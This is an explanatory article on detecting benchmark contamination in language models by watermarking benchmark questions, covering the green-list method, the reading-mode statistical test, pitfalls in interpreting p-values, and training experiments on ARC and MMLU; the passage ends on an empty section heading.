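# Detecting benchmark contamination by watermarking benchmark questions

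## Benchmark contamination and how a watermark is put into the questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use it to measure and compare language models by giving each model the same questions and scoring it on the share it answers correctly. The comparison only works if the questions are new to the model. If the model's training text included them, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect little more than memorization.

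Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for contamination indirectly. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) proposed that benchmark makers watermark their questions before release by rewriting each one with a language model that has a slight, secret bias towards some words over others. A model later trained on the rewritten questions picks up a trace of that bias, which a statistical test can look for.

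### How the questions get into training data

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and benchmarks are on the web too. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a search engine for such collections and looked for questions from 24 benchmarks. They counted a question as "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occurred somewhere in the collection. In DCLM-baseline, a collection of 17 terabytes of filtered web text, 27.7% of the questions were dirty for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. For ARC, a set of school science questions, the share was 32.3% in the easy part and 32.6% in the hard part. Across the benchmarks, more than four in five dirty questions appeared on a page that also gave the correct answer.

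Xu and colleagues traced several cases and found four routes to contamination. Some benchmarks, such as those built on mathematics competitions, take their questions from the web. Online quizzes and newer benchmarks borrow questions from older benchmarks. Blog posts and papers print questions as examples. Sometimes a benchmark question happens to match something already online. All four can happen without bad intent, but a developer who wants a better score can also add the questions to the training data on purpose.

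Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how contamination affects scores by deliberately contaminating models. They trained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which holds 5,000 competition problems. Scores hardly changed with up to about ten copies, but jumped to the maximum at around a hundred. The models had learned no mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero. Models this small cannot do competition mathematics, so their high scores came from memorisation alone, whereas a large model's would also reflect some real skill. A single copy made nearly all the models markedly better at predicting the test text. That is far fewer copies than it took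 to raise their scores, which is encouraging for anyone trying to detect contamination.

Large commercial models have the same problem. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI had released the benchmark in 2024, and it had become a standard industry measure. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the check that led to this decision, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description. In one case Google's model needed only the task's ID. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

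That evidence has some gaps. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks the models had memorised, and GPT-5 could see the solutions while it questioned them, so another model had to check the worst cases for hints. OpenAI's other complaint was that, of 138 tasks an earlier model often failed, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Still, verbatim recall of a fix is hard to explain without prior exposure.

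### Why earlier checks fall short

The obvious way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the questions. Xu and colleagues could do this because the collections they searched are public, but only the developer can search the training data of most commercial models. Even with access to the data, an exact search can miss a slightly reworded question, a limit that Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their own tool.

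Another family of methods, membership inference, uses only the model. The tester measures how well the model predicts a given text and takes suspiciously good predictions as a sign that it trained on that text. It is hard to decide how good a prediction must be to count as suspicious. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the tester would have to know how the same model would behave had it never seen the text, and nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial model to find out. Testers often use texts too recent for the model to have seen as a comparison, but these differ from older texts in other ways, such as the events they describe, and those differences alone can make them harder to predict. The tester therefore cannot bound the rate of false accusations. *Provable Training Data Identification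 for Large Language Models* (2025) also objects that these methods report average error rates, which guarantee nothing about any single accusation.

Membership inference may also have little signal to find. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes an evaluation, on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in which it did barely better than chance at telling training text from held-out text in the same collection. Pooling the weak signals from a whole dataset makes detection much easier, but Zhang and colleagues consider the error rates of the pooled methods unsound as well.

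A tester can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. This needs no access to the training data, but each test needs new questions as hard as the old ones, and these can leak once published. It is also easy to choose a flawed replacement benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, then retracted the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

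Zhang and colleagues do see a solution for data owners who act before they publish. Suppose a newspaper prints a random nine-digit number with each article, and later finds that a model predicts the printed number better than almost any other number it could have drawn. Because the newspaper drew the number at random, anyone can calculate the odds of that happening by luck. A watermark makes the same sort of random choice throughout the wording of a text. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* that membership inference on modern language models looks fundamentally hard, but that owners can make it more tractable by marking their data in advance.

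### Putting the watermark in

Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez, Saeed Mahloujifar, Alain Durmus and Chuan Guo, most of them from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, apply this idea to benchmarks. They posted their paper in February 2025, presented it that year at a watermarking workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, and revised it in July.

An earlier paper, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), introduced the watermark to make machine-written text recognisable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 or more. Software then turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token. The watermark is applied after the model computes the logits and before the software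 draws the token.

For a benchmark, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The makers give each question to a rephrasing model, in most of the experiments a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt asks for a version equivalent in logic, context and details, and adds: "Do not provide answers or solutions to the problem."
2. Before each new token, the software takes the last *k* tokens and a secret key, which is a private number, and feeds them into a hash function. This is a scrambling formula that always gives the same output for the same input, while any small change in the input gives an unrelated output.
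3. The result determines a pseudo-random half of the vocabulary, the green list for that position.
4. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token and leaves the other logits alone.
5. The model draws the next token from the altered probabilities, and the process returns to step 2 until the question is complete.

Anyone with the key can rebuild every green list from the finished text, without the rephrasing model. The lists look random to everyone else. Each benchmark has its own key, so a trace of the watermark in the model under test points to a specific benchmark.

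The number of preceding tokens, *k*, is the window size. The original scheme used a window of one. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) points out that an outsider with enough text could then work out a word's green list by noting which words follow it less often than expected. A wider window makes this harder, but it also makes the watermark more fragile, because changing one token changes the green lists for the next *k* positions.

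### Why the watermark needs freedom of wording

How strongly a position can carry the mark depends on how many good ways there are to continue the sentence. Take a point where only two tokens are possible, one green and one not, and leave aside the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random. Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. If the green token had probability *p*, its new probability is

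e^δ × *p* / (e^δ × *p* + 1 − *p*).

*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) derives the same expression for a whole green list, with *p* as the combined probability of all its tokens. For *p* = 0.4, the expression gives 2.96 / (2.96 + 0.6), or about 0.83, so the watermark makes the less likely word the clear favourite. For *p* = 0.01, it gives 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.99), or only about 0.07.

The hash could equally have made the other token green. Averaged over both possibilities, the model picks a green token about 87% of the time in the first case. In the second, where the next word is nearly certain, it does so about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from unmarked text, so such a position carries almost no watermark.

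Kirchenbauer and colleagues intended adding δ to leave near-certain words mostly alone and to affect the choice mainly where several words would do. After "Barack", for example, the token "Obama" is almost certain, and a stricter rule that banned every token outside the green list would often forbid it. A large enough δ changes even near-certain words. At δ = 4, the token with a 1% chance would come up about 36% of the time, and the text would have many odd word choices.

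Watermarking works least well on technical questions, because formulas, numbers and code leave little to rephrase. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) found that rephrasing carries a watermark well in prose such as novels and encyclopedia articles but poorly in computer code. They had Llama models rewrite short programs using a different watermark, which steers the random draw directly. With a 70-billion-parameter model, about nine in ten programs still worked, but the detector recognised essentially none of them at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. With an 8-billion-parameter model at a high temperature, the detector recognised 29% of the working programs, but only 71% of the programs worked.

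A better model is not always a better choice for rephrasing, because the larger model puts more probability on its top choice for the next word, which leaves less room for the watermark. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, Sander and colleagues had to raise δ to 8 to reach the share of green tokens that the 8-billion-parameter model gave at δ = 2. For mathematics and code, they suggest adding wordy watermarked text around the question instead.

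### A marked question, and what stays unmarked

Sander and colleagues illustrate the result with a question from ARC-Easy, the easy part of ARC. The original is an unfinished sentence saying that an object's acceleration depends on its mass and on another factor, which the pupil has to supply. The rephrasing model turned this sentence into a full question at each of four watermark strengths.

| Watermark strength (δ) | Green tokens | How the new question refers to acceleration |
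|---|---|---|
| 0 (no watermark) | 47% | "influence its rate of acceleration" |
| 0.5 | 55% | "influences the rate at which its acceleration changes over time" |
| 2 | 63% | "is a determining influence on its rate of acceleration" |
| 4 | 73% | "determines its acceleration" |

About 50% of the tokens in the unmarked version are green, as expected by chance, and the share rises with δ. The strongest watermark happens to give the shortest and clearest sentence: "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" The version at δ = 0.5 contains an error, since the rate at which acceleration changes is a different physical quantity from acceleration. A single question is very weak evidence. In a 15-token question, 11 or more tokens would be green by chance about one time in seventeen, so the test pools the whole benchmark.

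The method works only for questions that nobody has released yet. If the original wording is already in circulation, a model can learn the questions from that version without picking up any trace of the watermark. The experiments use ARC and MMLU, which have been public for years, as stand-ins for a future benchmark. The same limit applies to two of the four contamination routes that Xu and colleagues describe, those where the material was online before the benchmark existed. For example, SWE-bench Verified takes its bug reports and fixes from public projects, so a watermark on the benchmark's own copy would not reveal that a model had trained on the originals.

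The method also leaves the answers unchanged. Many are a few words or a single number, too short to carry a watermark. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who cheats on purpose could exploit this. The developer could show the model each question but train it only to predict the answer, so the model would never learn the watermarked wording. They designed the method mainly for accidental contamination.

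## The statistical test and what its p-value guarantees

The test for a trace of the watermark builds on *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, in which Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained on another model's watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark, which they call radioactivity. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a watermark, and another 100,000 without. They then fine-tuned (further trained) an older Llama model with 7 billion parameters on mixtures of the two. When 5% of the text carried the watermark, their test for the trace gave a p-value below 10^-5. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the watermark had not influenced the model.

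For that result, the researchers tested the model with watermarked text it had not trained on. When they used the training text itself, a watermarked share of 1% was enough for a p-value below 10^-30. Benchmark makers can run this easier test because they know exactly which questions may have leaked. But a benchmark usually makes up far less than 1% of a large model's training text, so the fine-tuning result doesn't show whether the method works for benchmarks.

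The trace is hard to find in a model's ordinary output. The green lists for different windows are unrelated, so training on the questions leaves a trace only at windows that occur in the questions, and most text contains few of those windows. The researchers therefore feed the watermarked text back into the model, a method they call reading mode.

### Reading mode

For a benchmark, the test runs as follows:

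1. The tester feeds a watermarked question into the suspect model.
2. At every position, the tester records the model's top prediction, the token with the highest logit given the question so far. The model then continues from the question's real next token, whatever it predicted.
3. Software rebuilds the green list for that position from the secret key and the question's last *k* tokens.
4. If the predicted token is on the green list, the software adds one to the score.
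5. The software scores each combination of window and predicted token only once, and skips it if it comes up again anywhere in the benchmark.

Suppose each word of the ARC-Easy question "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" is one token. After "determines its", the model's top prediction might be "acceleration" or "speed", and the tester only checks whether that word is green. A contaminated model has memorised some of the wording, so it tends to repeat the question's own tokens, most of which are green because of the watermark.

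A clean model should score 50%. For any given window, the key makes a token green or not with even odds, and nothing in the clean model's training depends on the outcome. The score stays at 50% even though the questions are full of green tokens and a clean model often predicts the next word correctly. Its prediction depends only on the earlier words, which the watermark chose using other green lists. If the predicted word happens to be green, the watermark has made that word more likely to appear next in the question, and if it isn't, less likely. A clean model's correct predictions are therefore green more than half the time and its wrong ones less than half, and the two effects cancel out.

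This argument fails when a window repeats within the text. Sander and colleagues give the example of a passage that contains the sentence "The weather is nice" twice. When a clean model reaches the second "weather is", it will probably predict "nice" by copying the first sentence, and "nice" is probably green because the watermark favored green tokens when the text was written. Their 2024 test therefore skips any window that has already appeared in the model's context. They tried the test on a model trained on no watermarked text, for which the p-value should average 0.5. It averaged 0.46 with this rule. Without the rule, it averaged 0.053, even though the software still scored each pair of window and token only once.

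In the benchmark paper, Sander and colleagues describe only the weaker rule, one score per pair. They seem to have used it in at least one run. With a window of zero, the whole benchmark has a single green list, so scoring each window once would have left one token, but they report about 5,000. However, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, removed repeated windows when they re-ran the test, and say that the original implementation does so too. Fernandez and colleagues also restate the test with the stricter rule, one score per window. The stricter rule is safer, although the difference is probably small for benchmarks because a short question seldom repeats a two-token window.

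### From a count to a p-value

If each scored token is like a fair coin toss for a clean model, the number of green predictions over *N* scored tokens follows a binomial distribution with mean *N*/2 and standard deviation √*N*/2. The p-value is the probability that a clean model would get at least the observed count.

Sander and colleagues tested a small model that had trained on the watermarked ARC-Easy questions 16 times. Of the roughly 47,000 tokens they scored, 53% were green. That is about 24,900 green tokens, compared with the 23,500 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 108, so the count is 13 standard deviations above the expected value. They report a p-value of about 10^-38.7.

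The same 53% is much weaker evidence in a short benchmark. Over 1,000 tokens, it amounts to 530 green tokens instead of the expected 500, which is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean and gives a p-value of about 0.03. A benchmark would need about 2,650 scored tokens for a 53% green share to give a p-value of 0.001.

The benchmark paper's formula for the p-value contains a small slip. It uses the regularised incomplete beta function, *I*, a standard way to add up binomial probabilities, and for *s* green tokens it reads

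p-value = *I*₀.₅(*s* + 1, *N* − *s*).

This is the probability of getting more than *s* green tokens, whereas the probability of getting *s* or more is *I*₀.₅(*s*, *N* − *s* + 1). The main text of the 2024 paper describes the first expression correctly, but its appendix has the same error. With 65 green tokens out of 100, the printed formula gives 0.0009 and the correct one 0.0018, which could change the result of a test at a threshold of 0.001. In the ARC-Easy case, the correction changes an already tiny p-value by about a tenth.

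### What a low p-value means

A more serious problem is that Sander and colleagues misinterpret the p-value in the benchmark paper. They call it "an upper bound to the probability that the model hasn't been trained" on the questions, which is a common mistake. The p-value is the probability that a clean model would score at least this high. The probability that a model with such a score is clean also depends on how common contamination is and how often the test detects it.

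Suppose that 10% of models are contaminated, that the test catches 80% of those, and that testers flag any model with a p-value of 0.001 or less. Of 1,000 models, 100 are contaminated and the test flags 80 of them. The other 900 are clean, and it flags 0.9 of them on average. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged models that are clean is

0.9 / (0.9 + 80) ≈ 1.1%.

That is eleven times the supposed upper bound of 0.1%. If only 1% of models were contaminated, the share would be about 11%. This matters little when the p-value is 10^-38.7, but it does matter near the threshold, particularly for anyone who runs many tests. Someone who checks 50 clean models against 20 benchmarks at a threshold of 0.001 should expect one false alarm.

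The paper also wrongly describes the range from −1 to 0 as a 99% confidence interval for the base-10 logarithm of a clean model's p-value. A clean model's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 10% chance of being below 0.1, which puts its logarithm below −1. The range therefore covers 90% of clean results. A 99% range would run from −2 to 0.

A low p-value is evidence that the watermark influenced the model's predictions. It doesn't show how the questions got into the training data, or whether anyone meant to put them there. A high p-value doesn't rule out contamination, because the test can miss it if the model trained on the questions too few times or the benchmark is too short.

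### Unlucky keys

The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all the keys the benchmark's makers might have drawn. For any one clean model, about one key in a thousand would give a p-value of 0.001 or less. But a benchmark has a single key, and the makers can't replace it after release. Clean models tend to make similar predictions, so an unlucky key could make many of them look contaminated.

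Small biases can also distort the test. Over 47,000 tokens, a model reaches a p-value of 0.001 when only about 50.7% of its predictions are green. Fernandez and colleagues point out that any particular key favours certain phrases, and that if these are common in ordinary language, the expected green share of unmarked text can move from 50% to, say, 50.5%. If a clean model's predictions shifted by that much, it would cross the 0.001 threshold about 18% of the time. Skipping repeats reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) also warns that natural biases in the distribution of tokens can make such tests inaccurate, and that this matters more when testers score more tokens. Unlucky keys cause trouble for other methods too. Huang and colleagues found that the test in *STAMP Your Content* by Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi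 (2025) can flag clean models more often than its nominal rate.

Some evidence suggests that reading mode is well calibrated. In 2024, Sander and colleagues ran it 24 times on a clean model, using eight watermark settings and more than 1.5 million tokens per run. The p-values averaged slightly below 0.5, which they attributed to remaining dependence between overlapping phrases. This rules out a large bias, but 24 runs are far too few to check a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

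In December 2025, Fernandez and colleagues described a remedy based on choosing the key more carefully. For each tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and each type of watermark, they tried 50 candidate keys on 100 unwatermarked texts of 800 characters each, and kept the key whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1. They then checked on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents that the chosen keys gave the expected rate of false alarms.

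The second step is probably more effective, because the 100 short texts contain only around 20,000 tokens. In a sample of that size, chance alone moves the green share by about a third of a percentage point, so a bias of half a point is easy to miss. Both steps also score the words of existing texts, whereas reading mode scores a model's predictions. Running reading mode on models released before the benchmark was written would be a more direct check, since these models must be clean. If they scored well above 50%, the makers could draw a new key and rewrite the questions before release.

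Benchmark makers can also break the test by choosing the rewrite with the most green tokens. Fernandez and colleagues tested WaterMax, a scheme that generates several versions of a passage without favouring green tokens and keeps the version that contains the most. On about 100,000 tokens of rephrased Dickens, a clean model got a p-value of 10^-6, a false alarm, compared with 0.93 under the ordinary green-list watermark. WaterMax keeps an opening partly because the words that follow it are green. A clean model that reads the opening will often predict those same words, so its predictions are green too often. For the same reason, makers who produce several watermarked versions of each question shouldn't choose the one with the most green tokens, though they can choose the clearest.

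### Models with different tokenizers

The green lists contain tokens, and different model families split text into different tokens. For example, the rephrasing model might split "acceleration" into "acceler" and "ation" while the suspect model keeps it whole. The suspect model's predictions therefore don't always match a token on the green lists.

In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Sander and colleagues used the same tokenizer for both models and listed this as a limitation. They suggested that testers could score only tokens found in both vocabularies, at the price of a weaker test. In April, Rastogi and colleagues also named the need for a shared tokenizer as a limit on where the method could apply. The July revision added a procedure for models with different tokenizers. Huang and colleagues describe the version they used, in which a position counts only if it meets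 two conditions:

- Both tokenizers have a boundary at that point, so that the text before it is the same under both. In the example above, the position after "acceler" would drop out, but the one after the whole word would stay.
- The suspect model's predicted token exists in both vocabularies.

The tester rebuilds the green list for each remaining position and applies the same binomial test to the smaller count. This shouldn't cause extra false alarms, because neither condition depends on whether the predicted token is green. But it makes contamination harder to detect, and more so when the two tokenizers have less in common.

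### Who can run the test

Reading mode requires grey-box access, meaning the tester must be able to feed in a text and see the model's prediction at each position. If the suspect model uses a different tokenizer, the tester also needs to know how it splits text. This is easy for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The test also takes little computation. In the 2024 experiments, Sander and colleagues needed about two hours on a single graphics processor for a million tokens, several times the length of the benchmarks in the later paper.

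Most leading commercial models offer only black-box access, where outsiders see only the text the model generates. Huang and colleagues cite Claude as a model whose interface exposes neither the tokenizer nor the next-token predictions. The developer has to run the test for such models. Sander and colleagues note that the developer can do this without sharing the weights, but outsiders then have to trust a company to report evidence against its own scores.

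Whoever runs the test also needs the secret key. If the benchmark's makers publish it, anyone can test an open-weight model, but a developer who wants to cheat can use it to find the green tokens and reword the questions until the watermark is gone. If they keep it private, they must run the tests themselves or give the key to testers they trust.

The 2024 paper also includes a test for black-box access, in which the tester prompts the model and scores the text it generates. This test is much weaker than reading mode. When 10% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked and Sander and colleagues scored 250,000 tokens, its typical p-value was about 10^-3, compared with 10^-12 for reading mode.

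## The authors' experiments: question quality and detection in models trained from scratch

The p-value calculation limits false alarms, but only experiments can show whether the questions still work after a language model rewrites them and how much contamination the test detects. Sander and colleagues examined both.

### Question quality after rewriting

The authors used ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge (the hard part of ARC) and MMLU* (a random subset of 5,000 MMLU questions). A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters rewrote every question at watermark strengths of δ = 0 (no watermark), 1, 2 and 4, with a watermark window of two tokens. At higher strengths, the model no longer produced usable text. The authors then gave the original and rewritten questions to three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and compared the scores.

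Each of the three models scored about the same on every version of ARC-Easy, even with 80% green tokens, and their ranking didn't change. The results on ARC-Challenge were similar. On MMLU*, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 38% to 42%. That rise is too large to be chance over 5,000 questions, but it also occurred when the rephrasing model used no watermark, so the rephrasing caused it rather than the watermark.

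A shift like this does no harm to a new benchmark if it affects all models equally, because nobody has scores on the original wording to compare with. It would matter if rewriting helped some models more than others, but the experiment tests this only weakly. The three models belong to the same family as the rephrasing model, and they differ so much in size that small changes to the questions would hardly alter their ranking. Models of similar strength from different companies would provide a harder test.

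Average scores can also hide damaged questions. Suppose rewriting makes 2% of the questions unanswerable, so that models guess among four options. A model that would otherwise score 80% then loses 0.02 × (80 − 25) = 1.1 points, too little to stand out in such a comparison.

Sander and colleagues show one damaged question, from ARC-Challenge. In the original, a force of 10 newtons accelerates an object at 3 metres per second squared, and the task is to find the force that would accelerate it at 6. The 8-billion-parameter model's version leaves out the 10-newton force and the acceleration it produces, so the question can't be answered. A 70-billion-parameter Llama kept this information. The larger model also fixed some other failures, especially in mathematics, but the researchers found the improvement hard to quantify and don't report how many questions either model damaged.

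The larger model's drawback is that it needs a much higher δ, 8 instead of 2, for the same share of green tokens. One possible reason is that it is more certain about each next word. Sander and colleagues also suggest that its logits may be larger numbers, in which case adding 2 to some of them changes less. They propose that people review each rewritten question and correct it where necessary. This is probably the safest remedy for a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

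### Training with known amounts of contamination

To measure how much contamination the test can catch, the researchers trained models from scratch, so that they knew exactly how often each one had seen the questions. The main models had 1 billion parameters and trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text from DCLM. Training took 10,000 steps, and at each step the model processed a batch of about 1 million tokens and adjusted its parameters.

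In some runs, the researchers replaced 4, 8 or 16 of these batches with benchmark text, calling each replacement a contamination. They spaced the replacements evenly between steps 2,500 and 7,500. The three benchmarks total about 500,000 tokens, so the model trained on every question about twice per contamination. After 16 contaminations, it had trained on each question about 32 times, although benchmark text made up only 0.16% of its training data.

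Each question appeared in the training data with its correct answer, after the labels "Question" and "Answer". To measure accuracy, the researchers checked which of the possible answers the model gave the highest probability. They did this once in the training format and once in a new one, which begins "During a lecture, the professor posed a question". The new format is more realistic because evaluators often add their own wording around questions, and a leaked file wouldn't include that wording.

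The uncontaminated model may still have been trained on some benchmark questions. Its training data came from DCLM, which is also the source of the collection in which Xu and colleagues found about a third of the ARC questions. But 10 billion tokens are well under 1% of that collection, so the training data probably included few of them. Any it did include had the original wording, which carries no watermark and so can't cause a false alarm.

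### How much contamination the test caught

These are the results for δ = 4, the strongest watermark, with accuracy measured in the new format. Brackets show the gain over the uncontaminated model in percentage points.

| Contaminations | ARC-Easy: p-value | ARC-Easy: accuracy | ARC-Challenge: p-value | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | MMLU*: p-value | MMLU*: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-0.3 | 53.5% | 10^-0.3 | 29.4% | 10^-0.9 | 30.6% |
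| 4 | 10^-3.0 | 57.9% (+4.3) | 10^-1.2 | 32.4% (+3.1) | 10^-5.7 | 35.7% (+5.1) |
| 8 | 10^-5.5 | 63.0% (+9.5) | 10^-4.5 | 39.3% (+9.9) | below 10^-12 | 40.8% (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10^-12 | 71.7% (+18.2) | below 10^-12 | 54.3% (+24.9) | below 10^-12 | 54.0% (+23.5) |

The test detects contamination on all three benchmarks after eight or more contaminations. Eight contaminations raised scores by about 10 points. After four, the test clearly detects contamination on MMLU* and just reaches a threshold of 0.001 on ARC-Easy. On ARC-Challenge, the p-value after four is about 0.06, so the test misses the contamination even though the score rose by 3.1 points. That gain is uncertain because ARC-Challenge is small enough for chance to move the difference between two models' scores by roughly two points.

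The missed detection looks worse when the models are evaluated in the training format. Four contaminations raised accuracy by 7.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 9.9 on ARC-Easy and 6.5 on MMLU*. The p-values stay the same because reading mode uses only the questions, not the evaluation format. The test would miss a seven-point gain on ARC-Challenge if an evaluator happened to use the format of the leaked file.

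The researchers report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much these p-values would vary. The ARC-Easy p-value after four contaminations is so close to 0.001 that a second run could easily put it on the other side of that value. The table also covers only the strongest watermark. Detection was weaker at lower δ, so benchmark makers who choose a weaker watermark to preserve question quality should expect to miss more contamination.

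### Benchmark size

Sander and colleagues put the miss on ARC-Challenge down to its size. It has about 64,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for ARC-Easy and 325,000 for MMLU*. Working backwards from the p-values supports this explanation. After the removal of repeats, ARC-Easy has about 47,000 tokens to score. If the other benchmarks keep the same proportion, ARC-Challenge has about 27,000 and MMLU* about 136,000. The p-values after four contaminations then correspond to green shares of about

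- 50.7% on ARC-Easy,
- 50.5% on ARC-Challenge,
- 50.6% on MMLU*.

The differences between these shares are small enough to be due to chance. All three benchmarks seem to have left about the same trace in the model, but they differed in the number of tokens available to detect it.

A trace of half a percentage point is also about as large as the bias an unlucky key could cause. The researchers tested the uncontaminated model with the same keys, and by the same calculation its green share was within about 0.2 points of 50% on all three benchmarks. This helps to rule out an unlucky key as the explanation.

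The paper appears to swap its question counts for ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which it gives as 1,172 and 2,372. With 112,000 and 64,000 tokens respectively, the easy questions would average 96 tokens and the hard ones only 27. Exchanging the counts gives averages of 47 and 55, which are far more plausible. The mistake doesn't affect the test, which depends on the number of tokens rather than questions.

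### Window size

The researchers also varied the window size. These are the results for ARC-Easy after 16 contaminations at δ = 4.

| Window size (*k*) | Scored tokens | Green predictions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 5,000 | 53% | 10^-6.1 |
| 1 | about 28,000 | 53% | 10^-25.9 |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 53% | 10^-38.7 |

A wider window helps detection because it produces more distinct combinations of window and predicted token, and so more tokens to score. A short window recurs more often in a text, always with the same green list, so the model gets more practice at favouring those tokens. The authors' earlier fine-tuning experiments showed this effect, but a benchmark has too few questions for the extra repetition to matter, and the green share is 53% at every window size.

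Window size made no noticeable difference to question quality, but Fernandez and colleagues advise against a window of zero because they found that it often garbles text and breaks the test's assumptions. The table doesn't show where the benefit stops, because its widest window is two tokens.

### Model size

Sander and colleagues repeated the training with models of 135 million and 360 million parameters. For the same number of contaminations, the smaller models memorised less, gained less accuracy and gave weaker evidence of contamination. The 1-billion-parameter model gained about 6 points on MMLU* with 4 contaminations, the 360-million one with 8 and the 135-million one with 16. At those levels, all three had p-values around 10^-5.

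The researchers conclude that the test effectively measures "cheating". On a given benchmark, the p-value seems to track how much the score is inflated, regardless of the model's size or how often it saw the questions. This is useful because a tester usually doesn't know how many times a question leaked or how well the model memorised it.

The p-value can't be used to compare inflation across benchmarks, though. A gain of roughly 10 points gave a p-value of 10^-5.5 on ARC-Easy and less than 10^-12 on the much longer MMLU*. The evidence also comes from models that scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU* before contamination. A strong model that already answers 90% of the questions correctly can gain at most 10 points by memorising them, so it could show clear signs of the watermark with hardly any inflation.

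### Other texts and other watermarks

All three benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary English prose, which carried a watermark well in the December 2025 study by Fernandez and colleagues. But in one of their examples, watermarking changed a line about the ghost in *A Christmas Carol* from "more of gravy than of grave" to "more of gristle than of flesh", which keeps the general idea but loses the pun. Questions about wordplay, quotations or exact definitions would need protection from this kind of change.

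Watermarking is also possible in other languages, but with a greater loss of meaning. At a high temperature, English Wikipedia text scored 0.95 for similarity to the original meaning and Russian text scored 0.84, though the measure may be more accurate for English.

The study also compared the green-list watermark with newer schemes. When the model drew its words in the ordinary way, the best balance between text quality and detectability came from Gumbel-max, which Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed in 2023. It has no green list. For each possible next token, the software computes a pseudo-random number *r* between 0 and 1 from the secret key and the preceding tokens. If the model gives that token probability *p*, its score is

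*r*^(1/*p*),

and the software picks the token with the highest score. Suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and draw the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. Their scores are 0.32 and 0.41, so the less likely token wins this time. Averaged over all possible keys, each token still comes up exactly as often as the model intended. The watermark shows because the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, which anyone with the key can recompute.

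Benchmark makers who prefer green lists can narrow the gap with beam search, which develops several versions of a sentence in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. This takes more computation, but a benchmark only has to be rewritten once. At the same watermark strength, beam search gave clearly better text for the green-list scheme and for the other schemes that allow it.

Code remained difficult to watermark under every scheme. For such material, Sander and colleagues had suggested a watermark that acts only where the model is uncertain about the next token. Fernandez and colleagues tried one called SWEET. As they increased the watermark strength, both SWEET and the ordinary green-list scheme broke programs faster than Gumbel-max did.

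These results may understate how well watermarking could work for code benchmarks. The study measured whether a detector could recognise a single short program, typically of 80 to 180 tokens. A contamination test pools evidence from a whole benchmark, so a watermark too faint to detect in one program might still be detectable across thousands. Nobody in the group has reported training a model on a watermarked code benchmark to test this.

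In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether other watermarks leave a trace in a model trained on them. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to mathematics problems and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 to 2,400 of these solutions. They compared Gumbel-max, Google's SynthID watermark and their own TextSeal, a variant of Gumbel-max that alternates between two keys. All three left traces that were easy to detect in reading mode. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10^-84, and it fell to about 10^-109 when they gave more weight to positions where the next word was uncertain. With equal amounts of training text, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace.

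This suggests that benchmark makers could use Gumbel-max instead of green lists, and that the trace also appears in a somewhat larger model. But detection was much easier here than in benchmark contamination, because the watermarked solutions were the only fine-tuning text and the test had between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens to score, at least 30 times as many as on ARC-Easy.

### What the training runs leave untested

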